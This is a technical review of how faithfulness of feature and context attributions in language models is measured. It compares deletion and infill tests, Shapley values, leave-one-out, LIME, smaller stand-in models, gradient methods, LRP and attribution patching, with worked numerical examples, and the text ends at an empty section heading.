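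Text has no neutral value comparable to a gray pixel. Some language models have no mask or padding token, and Edin and colleagues had to use an end-of-text marker for GPT-2. They suspect that putting this marker in the middle of a sentence disturbs the output even when it replaces an unimportant word. CC-SHAP also masks tokens, so its results may also depend on the choice of replacement token.

### Comparison with random words

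Deleting words can lower a model's confidence because the remaining text is unnatural. Deleting random words as well is one way to separate this effect from the quality of the attribution. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, removes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so about 50% is chance.

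In the paper's example, a model classifies "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with probability 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72. The two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, or 79%. If that is higher than the share preserved by 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two attribution methods (attention weights and gradients), and two ways of removing tokens. Deletion takes the tokens out, while retrieval infill replaces them with text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. The table shows attention win rates for two of the models on e-SNLI.

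| Model | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Llama ranks first under deletion but well behind Qwen under infill. Neither method is clearly correct. Deletion leaves a fragment unlike normal text, and infill can add words that push the model towards another answer, making a good attribution look worse.

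This was the largest gap in the study, but the median gap for attention across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset was only 1.7 percentage points. The direction also varied. On IMDB's long film reviews, most models did better with infill, and Llama 3.2 rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard correction to deletion scores. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both deletion and infill scores and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

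Under deletion, attributions also had a win rate below 50% against the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because 16 of the 18 win rates were between 39.9% and 50%, and several were within a point or two of chance.

Several other settings affected the results:

- **Type of mask.** For GPT-2 on a sentiment task, the attention win rate was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either of two mask tokens.
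- **Number of tokens kept.** For GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the test kept 10% of tokens, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when it kept half.
- **Wording of the prompt.** For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. The model's accuracy was only 31% to 34% on this three-way task, so the result may not apply to models that can do it.

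Some newer tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution, which introduces another setting. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. For a 100-word text, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60 words, and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20. The first may do better just because the model receives more of the text. The paper corrects for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, which doesn't change how each method ranks the words.

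### When criteria reverse each other's rankings

Even with all of these settings fixed, different faithfulness tests would still disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model output. The researchers prove that every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes in output that an attribution predicts and the actual changes.

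The proof uses a four-feature model that outputs 20 when all features are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Explanation (values for features 1 to 4) | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
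|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one criterion. The first explanation's values are exactly the leave-one-out effects, so leave-one-out would look like a perfect proxy if infidelity were the reference, and like the worst of the three options under either of the other two criteria. The example proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they do.

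Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, provide some evidence on frequency, for explanations written in ordinary language. They applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations from four models on six datasets. The first metric averages three checks:

1. The explanation contains enough information to answer questions generated from it.
2. The model changes its answer after reading a version of the explanation that supports another option.
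3. The model reports that it lacks information when important keywords are missing.

The second metric makes the smallest edit to the explanation that would support a different answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The two metrics disagreed on 36% to 67% of explanations, depending on the model and dataset. The average was 50%, about what you would get by replacing either metric with a coin toss. This is surprising because the second check in the first metric is almost the same test as the second metric.

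Part of the disagreement may come from how Dhaini and colleagues turned scores into labels. The second metric gives a yes or no, while the first gives a score from 0 to 1, so they counted an explanation as faithful on the first metric if it scored at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This should select about a quarter of the explanations, but for Mistral-7B on the math dataset GSM8K it selected at least 158 out of 250, probably because many explanations had the same score as the cut-off. The 50% disagreement rate therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the two metrics.

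### Disagreement without error

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria can give conflicting results without any of them being faulty. A list of important words could mean that the model's answer depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce the answer, which sufficiency tests. Both claims are about the model's behavior, and one can be true while the other is false. On this view, an evaluator should choose the criterion that fits the purpose of the explanation, since better measurement would not make the criteria agree.

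They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to explain why they refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on their own. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Shapley values measure how responsibility divides among the factors, but the effect of changing each factor alone would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

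Dhaini and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. They accept that their two metrics test different things, but advise evaluators to treat disagreement between the two as measurement uncertainty and report it.

The argument that different scores serve different purposes is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It is much weaker when a ranking changes with the mask token, the wording of the prompt or a percentile cut-off, because those choices rarely correspond to anything a user wants to know. The choice of baseline sometimes can. Comparing a refused applicant with one who narrowly qualified answers a meaningful question, but few people would care whether a test used a padding token or an unknown-word token.

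### Checks to run on the reference first

Before testing a proxy, an evaluator should decide what the explanation is supposed to show and choose a criterion that tests it. Three checks on part of the dataset can then show whether the resulting ranking is stable enough to serve as a reference. With 500 items per model, repeating the measurement on 50 adds 10% to the computation, and trying a second baseline on the same 50 adds about another 10%.

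**Repeat runs.** The evaluator recomputes the expensive score with new random samples and correlates the two rankings. Noise in this score limits how well any proxy can correlate with it, so this result is needed to interpret the proxy's correlation. A deletion test with a fixed order and baseline has no random element, so it gives the same score every time. It is then more useful to vary something that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt.

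The evaluator should recompute the reference score with a second baseline that differs in kind from the first, such as text from other examples instead of a mask token. If two models change places, as Llama and Qwen did, the reference does not support ranking one above the other, so the evaluator can treat them as tied and ignore that pair when scoring the proxy. If the proxy and the reference use the same baseline, the evaluator should also check that they still agree when the reference uses the other baseline.

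Normalizing the score matters when a deletion test compares different models, and much less when it compares attribution methods on one model. At token level, normalization often takes too much compute. With 100-token inputs, finding the score's limits for 50 items would take 2.5 million runs per model, about 12 times as many as CC-SHAP needs for all 500. Treating each sentence as one part makes it practical, because an input of 10 sentences has only 1,024 subsets, so the limits can be exact. For long inputs, comparison with 50 random sets, as in ICE, is also practical. It measures how far an attribution is above chance, but not how close it is to the best possible score for that model.

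## Removing parts of the input: leave-one-out, LIME and smaller models

Leave-one-out (LOO) and LIME can both replace a Shapley estimate, and either can run on a smaller model than the one being audited. Using a smaller model saves far more compute than switching methods, but the score then describes the smaller model.

### The leave-one-out score

Suppose a model has given response *R* to a question *Q* with a context *C*, which the evaluator divides into *n* passages. The LOO score of passage *i* is usually the fall in the log-probability of the response when that passage is missing:

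LOO(*i*) = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without passage *i*)

As in CC-SHAP, the response stays fixed, and the evaluator sums the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3.

The sum grows with the length of the response, so raw LOO scores for a one-word answer and a 100-word explanation are not comparable. Cosine similarity and rank correlation are unaffected by this difference in scale, but they do not remove the effect of the logarithm. If two words each double a probability, their effects add on the log scale but not on the probability scale. A LOO proxy in logs can therefore disagree with a Shapley reference in probabilities even if removing parts one at a time loses no information.

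A leave-one-out (LOO) score near zero may mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage contains the same information, or that the model's parameters already contain it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adopts the last interpretation. It converts positive LOO scores into shares and treats any passage with a below-average share as covered mainly by knowledge in the model's parameters. Duplicate passages could get the same label even if the parameters don't contain their information.

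### When leave-one-out equals the Shapley value

LOO scores and Shapley values are identical if every part adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else is present. To see how they differ otherwise, let *m*(*T*) be the joint effect of a group of parts *T*, meaning what the group adds beyond the effects of all the smaller groups inside it. Summing over every group that contains part *i*,

Shapley value of *i* = Σ *m*(*T*) / |*T*|

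LOO(*i*) = Σ *m*(*T*)

The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the parts that produce it, while leave-one-out (LOO) assigns the full effect to each of those parts. The table shows the result for two parts.

| How the output depends on the parts | Joint effect | Shapley values | LOO scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part adds 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The output is 1 only if both are present | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
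| The output is 1 if either is present | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in dividing credit among cooperating AI agents. In one case with three roles, the Shapley-style reference gave them 3, 11 and 0 points, and LOO gave them 0, 8 and 0. If the third role adds nothing, these figures imply that the second role alone would have earned all 14 points and the first alone 6. The first role's work was therefore redundant once the second was present, although the paper presents this as a case without redundancy. When every agent has an identical clone, LOO gives every agent zero credit, because the clone does the same work when an agent is removed.

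*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI-written search answer, therefore makes overlapping sources compete for the same credit. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before computing LOO scores. This handles copied text, but two documents that state the same fact in different words would still hide each other's influence.

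### LIME as a linear fit

For an input with *d* parts, LIME's random removals and linear fit work as follows:

1. Draw *n* random masks. Each mask *z* is a list of *d* ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it.
2. Run the model on each masked input and record its output *S*(*z*), for example the log-probability of the original response.
3. Give each mask a weight π(*z*), usually larger for masks that leave the input closer to the original.
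4. Find the coefficients *w* that minimize Σ π(*z*) [*w*·*z* − *S*(*z*)]² + λ*R*(*w*).

Each part's coefficient is its attribution. The last term is an optional penalty on large coefficients, which stabilizes the fit when there are few samples. ContextCite, a version of LIME for passages of context, uses a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

If the effects are additive, LIME fitted without a penalty recovers them exactly and so matches LOO and the Shapley values. Otherwise, LIME's result depends on how the evaluator draws and weights the masks. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, note that standard LIME draws the number of parts to remove at random from 1 to *d*, and by default uses thousands of samples regardless of *d*. Their variant, C-LIME, limits the samples to about 5 or 10 per part and removes at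 most a few parts at once.

C-LIME is part of a framework called MExGen, which also offers LOO and a local version of Shapley values. MExGen first scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. The researchers tested the three methods on summarization and question answering by deleting up to 20% of the tokens, most important first. LOO came within about 5% of the better of the other two methods in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and within about 10% in the eighth. LOO also beat PartitionSHAP, a standard Shapley tool that was allowed more model runs, in seven of the eight.

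This is good evidence that LOO finds influential text, but a deletion test favors LOO because its first step removes the top-ranked part from the full input, which is the same operation LOO uses to rank the parts. LOO's agreement with a Shapley reference could be much worse.

MExGen can also explain closed models that return only text, by measuring how similar each new output is to the original. For one summarization model, C-LIME scores based on each of five text measures correlated only moderately with those based on log-probabilities (Spearman 0.43 to 0.58). An evaluator who uses log-probabilities for open models and text similarity for closed ones would be comparing different quantities.

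Asking the model to rank the parts of its own input takes even less compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On news summaries, with log-probabilities available, leave-one-out (LOO) scored about twice as high as Granite's rankings (18.9 vs. 9.5 on one dataset and 16.9 vs. 7.1 on another). DeepSeek-V3's rankings came closer to LOO, scoring 10.5 against 12.3 on the first dataset and tying at 13.5 on the second.

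### How leave-one-out can reverse a ranking of models

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on a prompt with three parts, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if missing. The score is the cosine similarity between the attributions for the answer and for the explanation, as in CC-SHAP. Each explanation is a single output, which keeps the arithmetic short.

Model A's answer depends on (*x*₁ OR *x*₂) + 0.5*x*₃, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ might be two sentences that state the same fact, either of which is enough. Its explanation depends on *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₃, so it uses only one of these sentences. Model B is additive. Its answer depends on *x*₁ alone, and its explanation depends on 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂.

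The methods differ only on A's answer. For Shapley values, *x*₁ adds 1 if it comes before *x*₂ in the ordering and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.5, as is *x*₂'s. For LOO, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains.

| | Shapley values | LOO scores |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| A's explanation | (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| **Score for A** | **0.775** | **0.447** |
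| B's answer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B's explanation | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| **Score for B** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

With Shapley values, the products for A add up to 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the vectors have lengths 0.866 and 1.118, so the cosine is 0.75 / (0.866 × 1.118), or 0.775. With LOO, only the third part contributes, and the cosine is 0.25 / (0.5 × 1.118), or 0.447. The Shapley reference ranks A first, but LOO ranks B first. More samples would not change either ranking, because both calculations are exact.

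LIME can rank A and B in either order, depending on how many parts the masks remove. If each mask removes every part independently with probability *r*, and the fit has no weights or penalty, the coefficients of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for A's answer approach *r*, because each matters only when the other is missing. Removing half of the parts on average gives A a score of 0.775, the same as with Shapley values. Removing 10% gives 0.60, almost tied with B, and removing 5% gives 0.53. Staying close to the original input, as C-LIME does, avoids unnatural fragments of text but makes LIME behave more like LOO.

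Over many items, the ranking is at risk mainly if the models differ systematically, for example if one uses every mention of a repeated fact and another uses only the first. An evaluator can check for this by removing suspected duplicates in pairs. If removing both lowers the output much more than the sum of their separate LOO scores, LOO is missing a shared contribution.

### AttriBoT and the cost of leave-one-out

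Each LOO run covers nearly the whole context, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of passages. AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' system, reduces it in four ways. The formulas below use *P* for the audited model's parameters, *P*′ for a smaller model's parameters, *T* for the tokens per passage and *n* for the number of passages. The example is a 70-billion-parameter model with 100 passages of 50 tokens each.

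| Method | Operations | In the example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LOO | 2*PTn*(*n* − 1) | 6.9 × 10^16 | 1 |
| Cached activations | *PTn*(*n* − 1) | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2 |
| Hierarchical removal, with groups of *H* = 10 passages and a fraction β = 0.2 of the groups kept | 2*PTn*[(β² + 1/*H*)*n* − β − 1] | 9.0 × 10^15 | 7.7 |
| Stand-in model with 8 billion parameters | 2*P*′*Tn*(*n* − 1) | 7.9 × 10^15 | 8.8 |
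| Pruning with the same stand-in, with a fraction α = 0.1 of the passages kept | 2*PTn*[(α² + *P*′/*P*)*n* − α − *P*′/*P*] | 8.6 × 10^15 | 8.1 |

On a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second, plain LOO would take nearly 12 minutes per response and pruning about a minute and a half. The formulas leave out the computation for the question, the response and the initial run on the full context, which is small by comparison.

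**Cached activations.** In most language models, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Removing passage 60 therefore leaves the activations for the first 59 passages unchanged, and the software can reuse them. On average this halves the computation, and the scores change only by rounding error. The measured speedup was about 1.6 times, less than the expected 2. Shapley sampling and LIME gain much less from caching, because a random mask usually changes something near the start of the prompt.

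**Hierarchical removal.** The evaluator first scores whole groups of passages by removing each group, then scores the individual passages within the highest-scoring groups. This relies on a group's effect being close to the sum of its members' effects. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores was 0.97. Group removal also reveals the influence of two duplicate sentences in the same paragraph, although the second stage would still give each of them a score near zero.

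**Stand-in models.** The audited model writes the response, and a smaller model, usually from the same family, computes the LOO scores for it. The smaller model only has to assign the response a probability, so it doesn't need to be able to write it.

In pruning followed by exact scoring, a stand-in scores all the passages, and the audited model then rescores only the best few. The first stage takes most of the computation. In the example, the 8-billion-parameter model uses 7.9 × 10^15 operations to choose 10 passages, and the 70-billion-parameter model uses 0.6 × 10^15 to rescore them. A 1-billion-parameter stand-in would reduce the total to 1.6 × 10^15, a speedup of 43.

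The second stage gives exact LOO scores only for the shortened context. If pruning drops one of two duplicate passages, the other's score can rise from zero to its full effect. The new score may better reflect what influenced the response, but it isn't the LOO score for the original prompt.

### How well AttriBoT finds the important passages

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). They used exact LOO scores from Llama 3.1 70B as the reference. They counted a passage as important if a statistical test identified its reference score as a high outlier, then checked whether each lower-compute method ranked those passages at the top.

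On HotpotQA, sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Keeping the 8-billion-parameter model's top 10 sentences, out of an average of 41, retained 85% of the important ones. The other 15% cannot be recovered, because the audited model never rescores the sentences that the smaller model discards.

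These correlations are weak evidence about the order of the less important sentences. Pearson correlation compares scores instead of ranks, so a few very large effects can dominate it. Doubling all of one model's scores also leaves it unchanged.

Combining the methods gave speedups of more than 300 times, which made attribution about 30 times faster than generating the response. At equal accuracy, AttriBoT needed orders of magnitude less compute than ContextCite. That comparison somewhat favors AttriBoT, because accuracy was measured against LOO. ContextCite averages a passage's effect over many random contexts, so where passages overlap, it would differ from LOO even with unlimited samples.

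A newer method, from *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), avoids the growth in the number of runs without a second model. It fades passages out gradually instead of deleting them, by reducing the model's attention to them. This makes the output a smooth function of how far each passage has faded. The method computes the first-order effects of all passages exactly with gradients, estimates the higher-order terms by fading passages in random proportions, and runs ordinary LOO for the passages whose estimates look least certain.

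For an error of ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. However, the constants in the proof are so large that an error of 0.01 on the paper's scale requires about 3,000 exact evaluations in addition to the random ones. The method is therefore guaranteed to save evaluations only when the input has many thousands of parts. Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a single prompt with 12 passages, and they acknowledge that plain LOO may be faster in that setting. The higher-order terms did shrink for that prompt, as the proof requires.

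### Later tests of stand-in models

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model's LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations can stand in for another's, using 12 models including GPT-4o. It scored each explanation by how accurately its linear model predicted the audited model's outputs on masked inputs. For GPT-4o, explanations from Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were over 90% as accurate as GPT-4o's own. This test is lenient on tasks with two possible labels, because even a poor explanation can predict the outputs well if most masked inputs keep their original label.

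Before using a stand-in, Liu, Yu and colleagues compare it with the audited model on up to 50 examples and accept it only if a statistical test shows that its explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the audited model's. Then, for each input, they use the stand-in if both models give the same answer and the audited model if they don't. With LIME and GPT-4o, this reduced costs by an average factor of 8.7 on sentiment classification but only 3.4 on MMLU exam questions, probably because the models disagreed more often there. The researchers expect weaker agreement on tasks that need very advanced reasoning.

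They also used the explanations to shorten GPT-4o's prompts, removing as many worked examples as possible while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. For high-school chemistry, they could remove 49% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 41% using the stand-in's, and 29% by choosing at random. The stand-in's explanations therefore identified some, but not all, of the information that affected GPT-4o's performance.

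*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to trace the actions of GPT-4.1 agents to earlier steps in the agents' histories, such as the message that first supplied a booking number. Leave-one-out (LOO) took about 41 runs per question. The table shows how often the correct step ranked first or in the top five across 1,041 questions.

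| Stand-in | LOO, first | LOO, top five | ContextCite, first | ContextCite, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45% | 68% | 42% | 64% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32% | 56% | 38% | 59% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34% | 57% | 37% | 61% |

Switching the stand-in changed LOO's first-place accuracy by 13 percentage points, even though the audited agent and its actions were the same in every row. GPT-5.6 labeled the "correct" steps and human reviewers checked the labels, so the test measures whether a stand-in finds the right evidence, not whether GPT-4.1 used it.

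A further experiment used agents run by Qwen3.5-9B. Because this model's weights are public, the researchers could compare attributions computed from the acting model with those computed from other models. Models that reproduced the agent's actions more often did not consistently give better attributions. With the study's own gradient-based method, two Granite models ranked the annotated steps higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, although they reproduced its actions much less often. AttriBoT showed a similar pattern on HotpotQA, where its approximate scores stayed closer to human annotations of the important sentences than to the audited model's LOO scores.

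Stand-ins are also common in training-data attribution, the study of how training examples affect a model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on the same 10 datasets and checked whether changing the dataset affected their errors in the same way. The errors of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, despite using 175 times less training compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. With 370 times less compute, the correlation became weak on two of six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

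They also attributed the predictions of image classifiers to individual training images. On ImageNet, attributions from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's behavior with an average correlation of 0.19, almost as high as the 0.21 from the largest model's own attributions. Both correlations are low, so the small models only came close to a weak reference.

Similar design seems to matter more than similar size. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that stand-ins with a similar architecture worked well even with a different number of parameters, while a different architecture could make the attributions substantially worse. For context attribution, Liu and colleagues likewise found that AttriBoT was somewhat less accurate when the stand-in for Llama 70B or Qwen 72B was Mistral 7B rather than a model from the same family.

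### Why a stand-in cannot rank the models it replaces

Attributions computed with a stand-in model show how much the stand-in depends on each part of the text, not how much the original model does. This is often enough to find influential passages, because the passage that contains the answer tends to matter to any competent model. As an extreme example from training data attribution, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports that even randomly initialized language models produced attributions with meaningful patterns. Some of the information in an attribution evidently comes from the text rather than from what a model has learned.

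A proxy for comparing models must capture the differences between them. Suppose models A and B both answer "1912" to a question about a document and give the same explanation. A read the date in the document, while B had memorized it in training and would have given the same answer without the document. Exact LOO would show that removing the date has a large effect on A and almost none on B. A single stand-in model would give both identical scores, because it receives the same prompt and response each time.

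When the responses differ, they are the only source of differences in the scores. In a multiple-choice test, all models that choose the same option get the same attribution for their answers, so any difference in self-consistency comes from the wording of their explanations. A model that repeats the key words of the question might score well because the stand-in assigns those words a higher probability when they are in the prompt. The resulting ranking could be useful for comparing explanations as texts, but not for learning how the audited models produced them.

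Giving each model a stand-in from its own family recovers some of the missing information, but it adds a different error because some stand-ins match their models better than others. Suppose two audited models both have a true self-consistency of 0.50, measured as a correlation between attributions. One stand-in's attributions correlate with its model's at 0.94, and the other's at 0.88. If the errors are independent, the true self-consistency is multiplied by the square of each correlation, giving measured values of about 0.44 and 0.39. This gap of 0.05 would come entirely from the quality of the stand-ins, yet it is larger than the difference of 0.04 that Admoni and colleagues found between two Llama models with LIME.

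Pruning largely avoids this problem, because the final scores come from the audited model. The stand-in may still discard passages that mattered more to one model than to another. Since LOO scores depend on what else is in the prompt, an evaluator comparing models should give each of them the same shortened context, for example by combining the top 10 passages for each model's response. With two 70-billion-parameter models, a 1-billion-parameter stand-in and at most 20 passages in the combined list, the example above would take up to 3.7 × 10^15 operations per response, about a nineteenth as many as plain LOO.

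## Gradient estimates and where they go wrong

Gradient estimates take only a few passes through the model, but they assume that the effect of a large change, such as removing a word, is a scaled-up version of the effect of a tiny one. The resulting error varies between models and tasks, so gradient estimates are better for finding important components within one model than for comparing models.

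### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies the slope of the output *f* with respect to input *j* by that input's distance from its baseline:

(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ

A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers before processing it, so a token's score is the sum of this product over the numbers in that vector.

The slope at a single point can be misleading. For example, an output might rise one-for-one with an input until the input reaches 1, then stay level. At an input of 3, the slope is zero and so is the score, although resetting the input to its baseline of 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. Here the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the actual change in output.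 With enough points along the path, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, as Shapley values do.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients also treat joint effects differently. Suppose the output is the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and the baseline is zero. Gradient times input gives each input 24, the same as leave-one-out, while integrated gradients gives each input 8, the same as Shapley values. These matches hold for any sum of products in which no input appears twice in the same product. Real networks are more complicated, but gradient times input is the more natural proxy for a leave-one-out reference, and integrated gradients for a Shapley reference.

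For a one-token answer to a 100-token prompt, gradient times input takes about a hundredth of the operations of CC-SHAP's 201 masked runs, and integrated gradients with 25 steps takes about a quarter. Gradient methods compare less well on explanations, because a masked run covers all the explanation's tokens at once, while a backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. To attribute each token of a 100-token explanation separately, as CC-SHAP does, integrated gradients would need roughly ten times as many operations. This may be another reason Admoni and colleagues found integrated gradients more demanding than LIME.

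### Why LRP is a poor substitute for leave-one-out

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output's value, called its relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. This takes one forward and one backward pass, which makes LRP attractive as a proxy for leave-one-out (LOO). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why LRP approximates LOO poorly in transformers.

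One problem is multiplication, which transformers use throughout their attention layers. AttnLRP, a recent variant of LRP, splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, so the result depends on the order of the calculation. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 of the 24 units of relevance, and the 2 and the 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each. You et al. built two small image classifiers that compute the same function in different orders. The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79 instead of 1. Neither classifier's scores correlated much with LOO (0.07 and −0.07).

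The other problem is softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP approximates this step by its slope. When several raw scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal, and the slope gives little indication of what would happen if one input were removed. To test this explanation, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older variant that bypasses softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. They used BERT on short film-review sentences (SST) and long reviews (IMDB). The deletion score in the table measures how much better the prediction holds up when the least important words are removed first than when the most important ones are.

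| Method | Correlation with LOO, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Bypassing softmax more than doubled the correlation on short sentences, mostly through changes in the middle and later layers, but made almost no difference on long reviews. Neither variant came close to reproducing LOO scores. But both did at least as well as LOO on the deletion test, and about twice as well on IMDB. LRP may therefore be a reasonable way to find influential words even though it is a poor proxy for LOO.

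Integrated gradients did badly on both measures. On IMDB, removing the words it ranked highest hurt the prediction less than removing those it ranked lowest. The setup may partly explain this. For leave-one-out (LOO), the researchers hid words from the attention mechanism, whereas integrated gradients normally changes the words' vectors. They also scaled the scores for each input to sum to 1, which reverses their order if the original total is negative.

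### Attribution patching as a linear estimate

To derive attribution patching, let *a* be a component's activation on one prompt and *a* + δ its activation on a second prompt that differs in some detail. Let *M* be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct next token. Activation patching measures the effect directly:

Δ = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

Over a small enough range, a smooth function is close to a straight line. The first-order Taylor approximation uses this line to estimate the effect:

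Δ ≈ ∇*M*(*a*) · δ

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient for each number in the activation by the change in that number, then adds up the results.

The estimate takes one forward pass on each prompt to get all the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Exact patching of each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as the estimate. The gap is much larger for individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them all would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, or more than 120 years on a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second.

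The approximation works best when δ is small. Nanda found it decent for the output of a single attention head but bad for the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer.

It also fails completely for some choices of *M*. One common example is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before patching and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where every slope is zero. Every component therefore gets an estimate of zero, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They instead use measures such as the difference between two answers' scores.

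### Poor estimates that still found circuits

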